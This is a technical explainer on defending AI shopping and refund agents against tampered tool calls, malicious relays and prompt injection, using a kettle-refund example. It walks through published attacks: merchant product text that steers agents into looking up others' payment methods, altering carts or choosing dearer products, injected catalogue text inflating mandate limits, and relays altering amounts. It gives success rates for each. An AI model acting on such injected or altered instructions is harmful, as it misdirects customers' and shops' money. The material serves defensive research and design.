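The idempotency key can also expose some tampering. Suppose a faulty gateway changes 4200 to 42000 on the first attempt, and the correct amount reaches Stripe on the second. Stripe returns an error because the two requests have the same key but different amounts. But Stripe may delete a key after 24 hours, and a malicious refund tool can attach a new key to each request, so that Stripe treats each one as a separate refund.

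### Limits on the amount

According to Stripe's API reference, a shop can refund a payment in several parts, up to the amount not yet refunded. Adyen has a similar limit. If the customer bought other items in the same payment, the altered refund may still fall within the limit.

| Customer's payment | Already refunded | Left to refund | Request for 42000 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60.00 | $0 | 6000 cents | Rejected |
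| $500.00 | $0 | 50000 cents | Accepted |
| $500.00 | $100.00 | 40000 cents | Rejected |

The processor rejects the $420.00 refund if the customer bought only the kettle and $18.00 worth of mugs, but accepts it if the kettle was part of a $500.00 order. The most a tampered request can overpay is the amount left to refund minus the correct refund, which is $18.00 on the first order and $458.00 on the second. A refund lowered to $4.20 passes in every case.

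A refund tool could also send the correct amount too many times. Eleven refunds of $42.00 total $462.00, which still fits within a $500.00 payment. Each one looks normal, and a rule that holds refunds above $100.00 for a supervisor would not stop any of them.

The processor usually has a record of only the total payment, so it can't apply a tighter limit. The shop knows the kettle cost $42.00, so it could cap refunds for each item. The cap has to be enforced after the refund tool has acted, for example in the e-commerce platform, because the tool could bypass an earlier check.

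### Refunds to the original payment method

Stripe sends refunds only to the payment method the customer used, and the shop can't choose another. A malicious refund tool therefore can't send the kettle refund to a stranger by changing the payee.

The tool could still change which payment it refunds. Suppose a thief buys a $500.00 coffee machine from the shop, then gains control of the refund tool. When the model asks for a $42.00 refund on order 1042, the tool refunds the thief's payment instead. The money goes back to the card that made that payment, as the rule requires, and the thief keeps the coffee machine. The rule limits this fraud to people who have paid the shop, and to the amount they paid. The refund also leaves a record linking it to the thief's card.

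Exceptions bring the original problem back. A customer's card account may have closed, in which case the refund can fail and the shop has to pay some other way. The main alternatives differ in what an attacker could change:

| Alternative | What an attacker could change | Why the original-method rule doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Store credit or a gift card | The account or email address that receives it | The shop issues the credit itself |
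| Bank transfer | The account number | The shop makes a new payment |
| Refund unconnected to a payment | The card | The processor has no original card or amount to compare |

Adyen supports the last of these, which it calls an unreferenced refund, for in-person payments. A shop that rarely needs such alternatives can prevent the agent from using them. Stripe, for instance, offers restricted keys that permit only certain operations, so the refund tool could have a key that can create refunds but can't send money to new bank accounts. An employee would then handle refunds for customers whose cards are closed.

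### Cryptocurrency payees replaced in the browser

Cryptocurrency payments generally have no rule that refunds must return to the original payment method, and nobody can reverse a completed transfer without the recipient's cooperation. In September 2025, attackers exploited this by changing payees in web browsers. No AI agent was involved, but the attackers made the change at a similar point, after someone had decided whom to pay and before the payment took effect.

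The attackers sent Josh Junon, who maintained many popular JavaScript packages, a fake security email from an address imitating npm's. They used the login details they obtained to publish malicious versions of 18 packages on 8 September. These included chalk, which colours text in a terminal, and debug, which prints diagnostic messages. Aikido Security, which reported the compromise, put the packages' combined downloads at more than two billion a week.

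The added code ran when a website included one of the packages and a visitor opened the site. It worked in two ways:

- It searched the data passing between the browser and websites for cryptocurrency addresses, and replaced them with similar-looking addresses belonging to the attackers.
- If the visitor had a cryptocurrency wallet connected to the browser, it changed the recipient in a payment before the wallet asked the visitor to approve it.

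In the second case, the wallet validly signed a payment to the attackers. A visitor could prevent the theft only by checking the address on the approval screen, and long cryptocurrency addresses are hard to compare by eye.

npm and the maintainers removed most of the malicious versions within about two hours. The cloud security company Wiz nevertheless found the code in roughly one in ten of the cloud environments it examined. The thefts were tiny by comparison. The Security Alliance, a group that responds to cryptocurrency attacks, initially counted less than $50, and later counts were only somewhat higher. For the attackers to earn anything, a website had to install a malicious version during those two hours and publish it, and a visitor then had to send cryptocurrency through the site. Two billion weekly downloads is therefore a measure of how popular the packages were, and says little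 about the number of people at risk.

### European rules on amounts and payees

EU law requires many online payments to have an approval code that works for only one amount and one payee. This is called dynamic linking. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 sets out four conditions:

1. The payer sees the amount and the payee.
2. The approval code is specific to both.
3. The bank or other payment provider accepts the code only for the amount and payee that the payer approved.
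4. Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

Under dynamic linking, if a customer approves a payment of €42.00 to the shop and a program later changes it to €420.00, the approval code no longer works. But if the program changes the amount before the approval screen appears, the customer sees €420.00 and the code is valid for that amount. Dynamic linking then protects the customer only if they notice the wrong amount. It also requires the screen to show the actual transaction. In the Bybit cryptocurrency theft of February 2025, the people who approved the transfer saw a screen that misrepresented it.

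A card refund normally has no such code, because the shop's software requests it with an access key. Dynamic linking is more relevant when the shop refunds by bank transfer, because the shop is then the payer. But the regulation lets companies use dedicated payment systems without a code for each payment if regulators are satisfied that the systems are secure enough. An agent that sends refunds through such a system might never produce an approval screen.

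Since 9 October 2025, a second EU rule, Regulation (EU) 2024/886, has required payment providers in the euro area to offer a check of the payee's name against the account number for euro transfers. The check is free and happens before the payer approves the transfer. The provider reports whether the name matches, nearly matches or doesn't match. The payer can still go ahead after a warning, and a business that sends payments in batches can opt out.

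Suppose the shop owes Anna Berg €42.00 for a returned kettle, and the refund tool replaces her account number with a stranger's. The bank compares the name with the account and reports a mismatch. If the tool replaces the name as well, the check passes, because the bank doesn't know that the refund is owed to Anna. The mismatch warning also has to reach someone who will act on it, because a refund tool that alters payments can ignore the warning and confirm the payment.

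### The Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, applies a similar idea to purchases made by AI agents. It uses mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. The current version, 0.2, came out in April 2026. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for login standards, is taking over standardising the protocol.

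AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work of a purchase among five roles. A shopping agent finds the goods and assembles the purchase. The merchant supplies the goods, and the merchant's payment processor takes the payment. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, releases the means of payment. The fifth role is the trusted surface, a screen that no language model may control, which shows the user the agent's proposed action and obtains the user's approval.

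There are two kinds of mandate. The merchant uses the Checkout Mandate to confirm that the agent may buy the goods, and the payment companies use the Payment Mandate to confirm that it may pay for them. Each can be open, setting limits for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet, or closed, giving the details of one finished purchase.

| Record | Who signs it | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout, listing the goods and total | Merchant | Merchant, by comparing its hash with the one in the Checkout Mandate |
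| Closed mandates, user present | User, or the agent's provider after the user approves | Merchant for the checkout; credential provider, card network and processor for the payment |
| Open mandates, user absent later | User, or the agent's provider after the user approves | The same companies |
| Closed mandates, user absent | Shopping agent, with a key named in the open mandates | The same companies, which also check the limits in the open mandates |

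Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a $42.00 kettle and stays to approve the purchase. The merchant signs a checkout for one kettle at $42.00. The agent prepares both mandates, each containing a hash of that checkout, and the trusted surface shows them to the user. After the user approves, the Payment Mandate contains the merchant as payee, the chosen card and the amount 4200 (in cents). If a program later changes the amount to 42000, the signature check fails. If someone attaches the mandate to a different checkout, the hashes don't match.

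The signed limits matter more if the user leaves before the agent has found a kettle. AP2 defines several limits, including ones on the amount, the payee, the payment method and the number of purchases. Suppose the user allows up to $80.00 at any merchant, and the model chooses the $42.00 kettle. A relay changes the tool call to a $78.00 kettle from another merchant before the agent program receives it. The agent program may sign the wrong purchase, and every company will find it valid because it is within the user's limits. AP2 protects a payment from the moment of signing, but the damage from earlier changes is restricted only by the limits the user set.

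The documentation is inconsistent about the units for these limits. It defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but its example uses 100.50, which looks like dollars. Its example of a total budget, 1000.00, has no unit. If one company writes a $1,000 budget as 100000 cents and another reads the number as dollars, the limit becomes $100,000.

AP2 also relies partly on the agent to prevent duplicate purchases. The agent must not use an open mandate for a second purchase until it has received a receipt rejecting the first. A compromised agent program could ignore this rule. Duplicate purchases would then be blocked only if the payment companies refuse overlapping purchases, which AP2 allows but doesn't require.

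AP2 doesn't cover refunds. Its two mandates authorise a checkout and a payment, and the payee is by definition the merchant. A refund goes from the merchant to the customer, and the merchant authorises it. AP2 lets others define new kinds of mandate, so someone could create one for refunds. The signed records of a purchase could help a merchant check a refund, since they identify the payment, the amount and the payment method, but no company has to make that comparison before paying.

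The records can also help in a dispute. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it only to look for one. AP2 can show what limits the user approved and what each company saw, but Luitel points out that it doesn't decide who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the evidence.

### What happens before the mandate

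Two analyses published in 2026 examined what can go wrong before anyone signs a mandate. AP2's designers already assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker and rely on the signed limits to contain the harm.

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, catalogued 48 threats to AP2 0.2 and rated eight of them as high-risk. They found no complete public deployment to examine, so they built their own test system and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. Each attack exploits something that AP2's signatures don't protect:

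| What the attacker exploits | Result | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue text and a price quote | The user approves a higher limit than intended | Show the exact limits before signing |
| Similar tool names on a shared system | A competitor learns transaction details and uses them to call restricted payment tools | Tie each tool name to one server, and sign each call with the caller's identity and role |
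| A credential store shared by several merchants | One merchant obtains a payment token belonging to another's customer | Separate the records by merchant |
| The address that identifies the AP2 version | The purchase runs under version 0.1, without later protections against replay | Accept only an exact match |
| A risk score sent with the payment | A fraudster avoids an extra identity check | Accept only signed risk data |

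In the first attack, a user wants one camera for no more than $50. The shopping agent consists of several smaller agents, one of which compares proposed mandates with the user's request. An update to that agent's prompt has made it accept exceptions too readily. According to the merchant's catalogue, a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of authorisation, and the payee will be decided at checkout. The merchant's quote tool then returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee.

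The shopping agent turns this into a mandate with a maximum of 8000 cents and no restriction on who receives the money. The checking agent does not object. The trusted surface shows the user the $80 ceiling and the unrestricted payee, but describes them as room for checkout costs, and the user approves. The merchant later charges $80 for the same camera. Every signature is valid, and the payment falls within the signed limit.

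The attack is mostly prompt injection, but the same gap would allow output tampering. If the model correctly proposed a $50 limit and a relay changed it from 5000 to 8000 cents before the agent program built the mandate, the user would see the same screen and the payment companies would see the same valid signatures. Aviv and colleagues propose that the trusted surface display the exact maximum, state plainly when any payee is allowed, and refuse a limit higher than the user's. To detect the relay's change, the trusted surface would need to get the $50 limit directly from the user, not through the agent.

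In AP2's documentation, the trusted surface collects the risk data, which forms part of the Payment Mandate. Aviv and colleagues report that the reference implementation weakens this design by letting the shopping agent write the data in a changeable field sent alongside the mandate. A fraudster with a stolen card can therefore run an agent that falsely reports a low risk score and a completed identity check.

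The catalogue is more useful as a list of things to inspect than as an estimate of how often attacks will happen. One person assigned the original risk scores, assuming no defences were in place. Eight other people rated 25 of the threats, and their answers led to the same severity level in 111 of 120 ratings. This suggests that others can apply the scoring method consistently, but it doesn't show that the scores predict real losses.

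### Steering a shopping agent with product text

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) measured how often a malicious merchant could mislead an agent through product descriptions alone. They used AP2's sample software and the inexpensive Gemini Flash-Lite models associated with it.

| Attack | What the merchant's text makes the agent do | Success rate |
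|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Look up another person's payment methods | 90% of 50 trials |
| Branded Whisper | Build a cart with, for example, an extra item, a changed price or a different payee | 56% of 50 trials |
| Selection Whisper | Choose a more expensive product because of a claim about the cheaper one | 73.3% of 90 trials |

The first two percentages come from the last of three rounds in which the researchers improved the wording. In the first round, the attacks succeeded in 32% and 14% of trials. The third comes from a newer model than the other two. On the older model, Selection Whisper succeeded 23.3% of the time.

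Selection Whisper makes a claim about a product, such as that a cheaper kettle has been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one, so the model has no instruction to refuse. Across 17 Google models, the attack's success rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3%. It was 41.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Claude Opus 5, which often checked the claim with the merchant or declined to recommend the unfamiliar product. A model can evidently learn to resist this attack, but a merchant or payment company that receives an AP2 mandate can't choose which model produced it.

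All three attacks are prompt injection, but the defence that Louck and colleagues propose, called A-VIP, is also relevant to output tampering, because its main checks examine the resulting purchase and not the model's reasoning:

1. **Payment methods.** The agent can no longer name the person whose payment methods it wants. It receives a single-use token tied to the current user's session, the cart and the merchant, and the token soon expires.
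2. **The cart.** The agent program records each product and price when the merchant displays them. A-VIP later rejects a cart with an item that the merchant never displayed, a different price, too many units, a total that doesn't add up, or a payee other than the merchant that displayed the product.
3. **The choice.** If the user set no spending limit and the agent picks a dearer product than the cheapest suitable one, A-VIP asks the user to confirm.

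The second check would catch a relay that changed the price of a $42.00 kettle to $420.00 in the cart, since the recorded price would still be $42.00. It wouldn't help if the relay changed the price in the merchant's listing before the agent program recorded it, because the record and the cart would then contain the same false price.

Louck and colleagues report that the first two checks block their attacks without false alarms. That claim rests mainly on the checks' design, which uses exact comparisons and simple arithmetic. The measured evidence for the cart check comes from a test in which it accepted all 68 carts, whose contents matched the listing. Those carts came from successful Selection Whisper attacks, so the test also shows that the check can't detect a bad choice. In real shops, an undisclosed delivery charge would also trigger a rejection, though many customers would welcome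 that.

The third check triggered a confirmation request in all 68 of those cases. It also triggered one for all 16 legitimate purchases of a more expensive product where the user had set no budget, but for none of the eight where the user had set one. Stating a budget therefore removes the unnecessary requests. The check doesn't protect a user who approves everything without reading, and it doesn't trigger a request if the merchant promotes a bad product at the lowest price.

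AP2's existing limits also worked well when someone filled them in. Louck and colleagues applied them to manipulated purchases from 27 models. A list of allowed payees rejected all 634 purchases that sent money to the wrong merchant. A maximum equal to the displayed price of $349.00 rejected all 534 that raised the price to $401.35. The maximum missed all 597 purchases with an added item, because the total stayed the same, but A-VIP's comparison with the listing catches those.

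AP2's sample agent for absent users fills in both limits. The sample for users who are present leaves them empty, presumably because the user approves the finished cart. That relies entirely on the user to notice an extra $52.35 or an unfamiliar payee.

A-VIP doesn't cover refunds either, and Louck and colleagues leave those to the payment companies. A shop could still use A-VIP's second check for refunds. The shop already has a record of what the customer bought, so a program placed after the refund tool could compare each refund with the price of the returned item and the payment for that order. The program would reject a $420.00 refund for the kettle, even on a $500.00 order, and any second refund for the same kettle.

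## Policy gates, anomaly detection and logs

A shop can check tool calls on its own computers without help from the model provider or the relay. It can apply fixed rules to each call, score how suspicious the call looks, or log it for later review. These methods all use *c′*, the call that arrived, because the agent program has no separate copy of *c*. They can help the shop judge whether a $420.00 refund is acceptable, but not whether the model generated that call.

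### Policy gates

A policy gate is a program that applies fixed rules to a tool call before the agent program carries it out. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines it as a function:

```
g(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject
```

The gate uses no language model, so the same inputs always give the same answer. If a call breaks a rule, the gate stops it and gives the agent the reason, so the agent can try something else. Otherwise the call goes ahead unchanged. For the kettle refund, the database state includes what the customer paid, so one rule might reject any refund larger than the price of the item.

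If the gate can't reach the orders database to look up the price, it can either fail closed, which rejects the refund, or fail open, which lets it through unchecked. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* fail open so that a fault in a gate doesn't block legitimate work. This is reasonable there because those gates exist to catch an agent's own breaches of company policy. It is risky against tampering, because an attacker could disable the gate by making it crash. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which screens coding agents' prompts for sensitive data, fails closed. It blocks a prompt if its classifier takes too long, returns an error or gives an answer the software can't interpret.

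A gate can also fail open by accident. Developers can build one for Claude Code as a hook that runs before each tool call. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* points out that the hook blocks a call only if it returns a denial or one particular error code. If the hook crashes with a different code or takes too long, the call continues through the normal approval process, and in a session with automatic approval, it runs. A misspelled file path in the settings disables the hook without warning. Developers should therefore test the gate with a call it should reject and with one that makes it crash.

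### How well gates stop altered commands

Liu and colleagues tested a fail-closed gate for shell commands. It blocked any command that downloaded something from a domain, or installed a package, that was not on its approved lists. They used scripts to generate the test data: 1,000 harmless commands, 500 in which a relay had substituted an attacker's command, and 500 in which it had replaced a package name with a similar one.

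The gate blocked all 1,000 altered commands and 1.0% of the harmless ones. All ten false alarms were installer downloads from mirror sites missing from the list of allowed domains. The package list is essential because a package with a misleading name can come from the same public index as the real one, and a gate that checks only domains would allow it.

The perfect score depended on the attacker not knowing the rules. The gate missed every sample in another test, where the attacker's code came from an approved domain or was already on the machine. Liu and colleagues still consider the gate the strongest defence users can install immediately, but recommend it as a coarse filter for obviously dangerous commands.

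A gate of this type did much worse against a more varied set of attacks. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tested two defences on the 1,200 runs described earlier, with Claude Code as the agent program. One was a list of approved domains and packages. The other was a review by a second language model, which received a summary of the task, the recent tool calls and the call awaiting approval. The reviewing model connected directly to its provider, so the relay could not alter the review.

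| Defence | Malicious calls blocked | Harmless calls, as a share of all blocked calls |
|---|---|---|
| Approved domains and packages | 30.8–44.1% | 29.7–43.9% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.8–64.4% | 21.1–25.9% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.1–62.1% | 9.0–14.3% |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 40.3–49.9% | 41.0–53.2% |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.8–64.0% | 14.9–20.4% |

The ranges cover four ways of altering the response. The list did worse than in Liu and colleagues' test because many of these malicious calls involved no unfamiliar domain or package, such as some that edited a file to introduce a bug. The reviewing models could assess the whole effect of a call, and three of the four generally blocked more malicious calls than the list did while stopping fewer harmless ones. But they still let through between a third and three-fifths of the malicious calls. The direct connection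 probably explains much of the improvement over the agents' built-in reviews, which had gone through the relay and blocked nothing.

A gate can check a response more reliably when the agent program already has some information about what the correct response should be. Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They confirmed no malicious additions in 3,332 responses to ordinary programming requests. However, four relays returned tool calls in reply to requests that had explicitly disabled tools. None did so when the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. The calls were not necessarily malicious, since a relay could also return them if it lost the setting while converting a request to another format. Whatever the cause, the gate can reject these calls because the agent program itself disabled tools.

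### Anomaly scores

Anomaly detection gives each returned call a suspicion score and flags calls above a chosen threshold. Liu and colleagues' version had no original call to compare against and scored features such as risky patterns in shell commands and how random the arguments looked.

| Type of change | Flagged at 6.7% false positives | Flagged at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Plain substitution of a command | 89.0% | 43.5% |
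| Package replaced with a similar name | 50.0% | Almost none |
| Substitution only under certain conditions | 50.9% | Not reported |

Suppose the shop's agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day, and a relay alters one of them by plain substitution. At the looser threshold, the shop would have an 89% chance of flagging the altered call, but it would also flag about 67 harmless ones. At the stricter threshold, it would have about ten false alarms but would probably miss the altered call. Liu and colleagues suggest using the scores to decide which calls a person should review first. The test data were again synthetic, and these rates could be different for refunds, because an amount of 42000 contains nothing as distinctive as a dangerous shell command.

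Luo and colleagues found that anomaly detection did even worse when the relay made careful edits to program code. They tested several detectors on 353 altered solutions from APPS and 58 altered Django fixes, allowing a false-positive rate of 5%. The best was a perplexity filter, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. It detected 30% of the APPS changes but only 9% of the Django ones. A classifier trained to recognise prompt injection detected 2% of the APPS changes and 9% of the Django ones. Fixed rules written for Open Policy Agent, a common program for running policy gates, detected none. These tools missed most of the changes because the altered code was valid and looked like normal code.

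A statistical test over many responses was more successful. It compared responses that had come through the relay with genuine ones from the model, and detected a difference in 54.2% of runs with altered responses, compared with about 5% expected by chance. This result contradicts Luo and colleagues' own description of the altered responses as statistically indistinguishable from honest ones. But the test needs a supply of genuine responses and can't identify which tool call the relay changed.

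Luo and colleagues also suggest monitoring token usage. A relay that uses the model to rewrite the surrounding text makes an extra request, which roughly doubles the tokens used for that turn. But the relay reports the usage to the customer, so a dishonest one could report a normal count after tampering. Wu and colleagues also found five relays that reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests, so a high count may reflect hidden instructions or inflated billing instead of a rewrite.

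### Logs

A log can help the shop investigate an altered refund, but it can't stop one. The log that Liu and colleagues tested stores the request, the response, the relay's address, details of the TLS connection and a hash of the raw response. Each entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes, so a day of 10,000 calls would need less than 13 megabytes.

The log should be append-only. A transparency log, which resembles the database ledgers described earlier, is one way to achieve this. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, the log's operator signs its latest digest. Anyone can then check that an entry is in the log and that a later version keeps everything in the earlier one.

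Suppose the shop learns that a relay it used for three months had been altering tool calls after the first 50 requests. The shop could use its log to find which sessions went through that relay, what refunds the agent program was told to make, and which passwords and keys appeared in the traffic and need replacing. The log shouldn't contain the secrets themselves, and the shop should store it where the relay can't access it.

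The log would not show which refunds the relay had altered. It records only *c′*, so a refund raised to $420.00 would appear as $420.00. To find them, the shop would have to compare each refund with the customer's order and complaint. If the relay had passed requests to other relays, the log would contain only the first relay's address.

### Defences against prompt injection

Many companies already protect their agents against prompt injection, and Luo and colleagues tested whether four such defences would also stop a relay:

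- **Delimiters** mark text from outside sources so that the model treats it as data and not as instructions.
- **Sandwich prompts** repeat the user's request after each tool result, to remind the model of its task.
- **Known-answer detection** asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text under examination. If the word is missing from the reply, the text probably contained an instruction that the model followed.
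- **CaMeL** splits the work between two models. As *AutoDojo* (2026) explains, a privileged model writes a program from the user's request alone, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call tools.

The tests used Claude Opus 4.6 on AgentDojo:

| Defence | Attack success in banking | Attack success on average | User tasks completed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 74.6% | 87.2%, with no attack |
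| Delimiters | 79.9% | 52.9% | 71.9% |
| Sandwich prompts | 81.2% | 52.0% | 69.1% |
| Known-answer detection | 77.1% | 45.6% | 48.3% |
| CaMeL, after the relay adapted | 75.8% | 50.1% | 37.9% |

The defences reduced the average attack success rate by between 21.7 and 29.0 percentage points, but they made little difference in banking, the category closest to refunds. Part of the reduction may have come from agents abandoning more tasks, which gave them fewer opportunities to carry out the attacker's action. Task completion fell by 15.3 to 49.3 points, but it was measured in the same runs as the attacks, so the drop combines the effect of the defence with the damage done by the relay.

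Delimiters and sandwich prompts help the model make the right decision, but the relay changes the amount after that decision. Known-answer detection looks for text that gives a model instructions, so it isn't designed to catch a changed number in a refund call.

CaMeL initially held the relay's success rate to 14.5%. It acts on the program that the privileged model writes, so a separate tool call that the relay added had little effect. When the relay put its action inside the program instead, its success rate rose to 50.1%, because CaMeL assumes that it receives the program exactly as the privileged model wrote it.

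The result therefore doesn't show how well CaMeL defends against prompt injection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo it was substantially more secure than sandwich prompts and several other defences, with a modest drop in completed tasks. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested it with GPT-5.2 against planted text that corrupts the data an agent reads but gives the agent no instructions. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against the undefended agent, 23.1% against CaMeL's normal version, and never against its strictest version. A shop whose agent reads customers' emails could benefit from CaMeL and still need a separate defence against tampering by its relay.

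### Limiting the loss from a tampered refund

Suppose the shop's gate allows any refund up to the price of the returned item. A relay could then make these changes to refunds for a $42.00 kettle:

| Model's decision | Call that arrives | Gate's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $42.00 | $420.00 | Rejects it | The refund waits, and nobody is overpaid |
| Refund $42.00 | $24.00 | Allows it | The customer is $18.00 short |
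| Refund $10.00 for a dent | $42.00 | Allows it | The shop overpays by $32.00 |
| Refuse a refund | $42.00 | Allows it | The shop loses $42.00 |

The gate misses any change from one permitted amount to another. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that manage computer networks, makes the general point that a gate protects only as far as its rules reach. The shop could write stricter rules, such as a fixed refund for each type of damage. If the rules allowed only one amount in each case, the gate would catch every change to the amount, but the rules would already determine the refund and the shop would hardly need a model to choose it.

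Looser rules are still useful because they limit the size of a loss. With this gate, a single tampered refund for the kettle can cost the shop no more than $42.00. The shop could also limit refunds made without a supervisor to a total of $1,000 a day, however many false refunds the relay requested. The gate has to keep the running total itself, because a figure supplied in the tool call could also be false. The limit should be close to the shop's normal daily refunds, because a high limit permits a larger theft, while a very low one would make it easy for the relay to use up the allowance and leave real customers waiting.

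These limits, like the per-item refund cap, also need enforcing after the refund tool has acted, wherever the e-commerce platform or payment processor allows it.

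## Signing tool calls and attesting relays

A policy gate can't verify that a call is the one the model made. If the model provider signs each call, the agent program can detect any change a relay has made. Alternatively, the relay can run inside protected hardware, so that not even its operator can read or change a call. Signing needs the provider's cooperation, and protected hardware needs the relay operator's.

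### How sign-c works

The most detailed signing scheme is sign-c, which Luo and colleagues proposed in May 2026. It adds two small programs to the path. The signing gateway stands in front of the model, on the provider's side of the relay, and holds a private key. The shim runs beside the agent program, on the shop's side, and has the matching public key. Each response goes through five steps:

1. The signing gateway picks out the parts of the response that determine what the agent will do. These are the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and the finish reason, a code for why the model stopped writing.
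2. It puts these parts into a canonical form, so that the same calls always produce the same text.
3. It combines a hash of that text with the session, the turn and a hash of the request that the model was answering.
4. It signs the combination and sends the signature along with the response.
5. The shim builds the same combination from the response that arrived and its own record of the session, turn and request. It passes the tool calls to the agent program only if the signature is valid for that combination.

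The combination, or binding, has this formula:

```
b = (s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c)))
```

- *b* is the binding, which the signing gateway signs;
- *s* identifies the session, one conversation between the agent and the model;
- *t* is the number of the turn, one request and its response;
- *q* is the request;
- *c* is the list of tool calls that the model emitted, with the finish reason;
- κ (the Greek letter kappa) puts a message into canonical form;
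- *H* is a hash function.

The shim calculates the last term from *c′*, the calls that arrived, so the two hashes match only if *c′* has the same canonical form as *c*. The shim also signs each outgoing request with its own key, because a relay can alter requests as well as responses. The signing gateway checks this signature before the model receives the request.

### The refund call with a signature

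For the kettle refund, the canonical form might put the fields in alphabetical order and remove all spaces. Ignoring the line breaks, it would look like this:

```json
{"calls":[{"arguments":{"amount":4200,"currency":"USD",
"order":"1042","to":"original_card"},
"id":"call_31","name":"refund_payment"}],
"finish":"tool_use"}
```

Suppose the model emits this call in turn 6 of session 88. The relay could then do any of the following:

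| What the relay does | What the shim finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the currency before the amount and adds spaces | The same canonical form, so the same hash | Accepted |
| Changes 4200 to 42000 | A different hash of the tool calls | Rejected |
| Adds a second refund call | A different hash of the tool calls | Rejected |
| Delivers the response from turn 6 again in turn 7 | A matching hash of the tool calls, but the wrong turn | Rejected |
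| Delivers a signed refund from another customer's conversation | The wrong session | Rejected |

The signature includes the session and turn to catch replays like the one in turn 7, where the response is unaltered and carries the provider's valid signature. If the signature covered only the tool calls, a customer who wrote back to say thank you could receive a second $42.00. The shim reports an altered call, an altered request and a replayed turn as different errors, so the shop's engineers can tell what the relay did.

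The hash of the request ties the response to the question the model answered. Luo and colleagues define the canonical form as the tool calls and the finish reason, which works for a response. The canonical form of a request would also have to include the customer's message. Otherwise a relay could rewrite that message without changing the hash.

### Why the provider doesn't sign the raw bytes

A provider could more simply sign the exact bytes of each response, as Flores proposes in a draft internet standard. But even an honest relay often changes those bytes. It may parse a response and write it back with the fields in a different order, or join the fragments of a streamed response. Either change would break the signature, and a shop that saw the check fail on legitimate traffic every day would soon turn it off.

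Luo and colleagues used 439 pairs of honest and altered APPS solutions to compare several choices of what to sign. A signature on the raw bytes failed if a relay reordered even one field. Signing the model's explanatory text along with its tool calls caused every reformatted response to be rejected. A signature that left out the part that determined the agent's action caught no tampering. Signing the tool calls and finish reason in canonical form caught all the tampering, with no false rejections.

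The two programs must follow the same rules for the canonical form. They must agree, for example, on whether 4200 and 4200.0 are the same amount. They also need a rule for messages with two "amount" fields, because some programs use the first and others the last. Without one, the shim could accept a refund of $42.00 and the agent program could then read $420.00 from the same message. The shim can avoid this by rejecting repeated fields or by giving the agent program the canonical text it checked.

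### Keys and the rule that a route must be signed

A relay can also change the amount and delete the signature. If the shim takes an unsigned response to mean that the provider doesn't sign, the $420.00 refund goes ahead. Before any traffic arrives, the shim therefore needs the provider's public key and the rule that every response on this route must have a signature. Neither can come through the relay, because it could report that the provider doesn't sign, or replace the provider's key with its own and sign the altered calls.

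Luo and colleagues suggest two ways to deliver the key and the rule to the shim. If the shop's computers can reach the provider directly, the shim can fetch them over TLS from a fixed address on the provider's website. If all traffic has to go through the relay, the shim's installation package can include them, much as browsers come with a list of websites that require encryption. The package itself needs a signature, and the shop has to get it from someone other than the relay's operator.

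Once the shim has the key and the rule, it rejects any response whose signature a relay has removed or forged. It also rejects the response if the relay sends the request to another provider's model, because the key doesn't match. The relay can still stop forwarding messages, which leaves customers waiting but is easy to notice. Luo and colleagues expect each provider to need only one key pair, in which case the key alone wouldn't reveal a switch between two of the same provider's models.

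A program can easily lose this protection by accident. The library *llm sign*, which signs and checks responses in OpenAI's format, has a mode for clients that use both signing and non-signing providers. For an unsigned response, this mode raises no error and gives the validity as "None", meaning there was no signature to check. Code that rejects only responses marked "False" would therefore accept a tampered response with its signature removed. The library also lets clients save a provider's key in advance, but they still have to refuse unsigned responses.

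### Test results for sign-c

In Luo and colleagues' tests, the shim rejected every tampered call, including all 353 altered APPS solutions and all 58 altered Django fixes. It cut the relay's average success rate on AgentDojo from 74.6% to zero. The mathematics nearly guarantees this result, since the relay would have had to forge a signature to get an altered call accepted.

The rate of false rejections is more informative, because it depends on how relays behave in practice. The shim accepted all 694 untampered AgentDojo responses and all the original programming solutions. But the relay in these tests only reordered fields and changed spacing. It didn't reassemble streams or convert between providers' formats, which are among the most common things relays do.

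The shim stopped the attacks, but agents in two of the four AgentDojo categories completed fewer tasks than they had without an attack:

| Category | Tasks completed with no attack | Tasks completed under attack with sign-c |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 81.2% | 75.0% |
| Office software | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Slack | 95.2% | 76.2% |
| Travel | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The categories are small, and the losses correspond to one banking task out of 16 and four Slack tasks out of 21. Some of the difference may be chance, because each figure comes from a single run. Some may also arise because the shim fails closed. When it rejects a call, the agent may be unable to finish the job, so a hostile relay can still block work even though it can no longer corrupt it.

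Signing, checking and encrypting added about 3 milliseconds to a typical call, or 0.0167% of the time the model took to respond. The percentage is low partly because the typical response took almost 18 seconds. For a one-second response it would be about 0.3%, which is still negligible.

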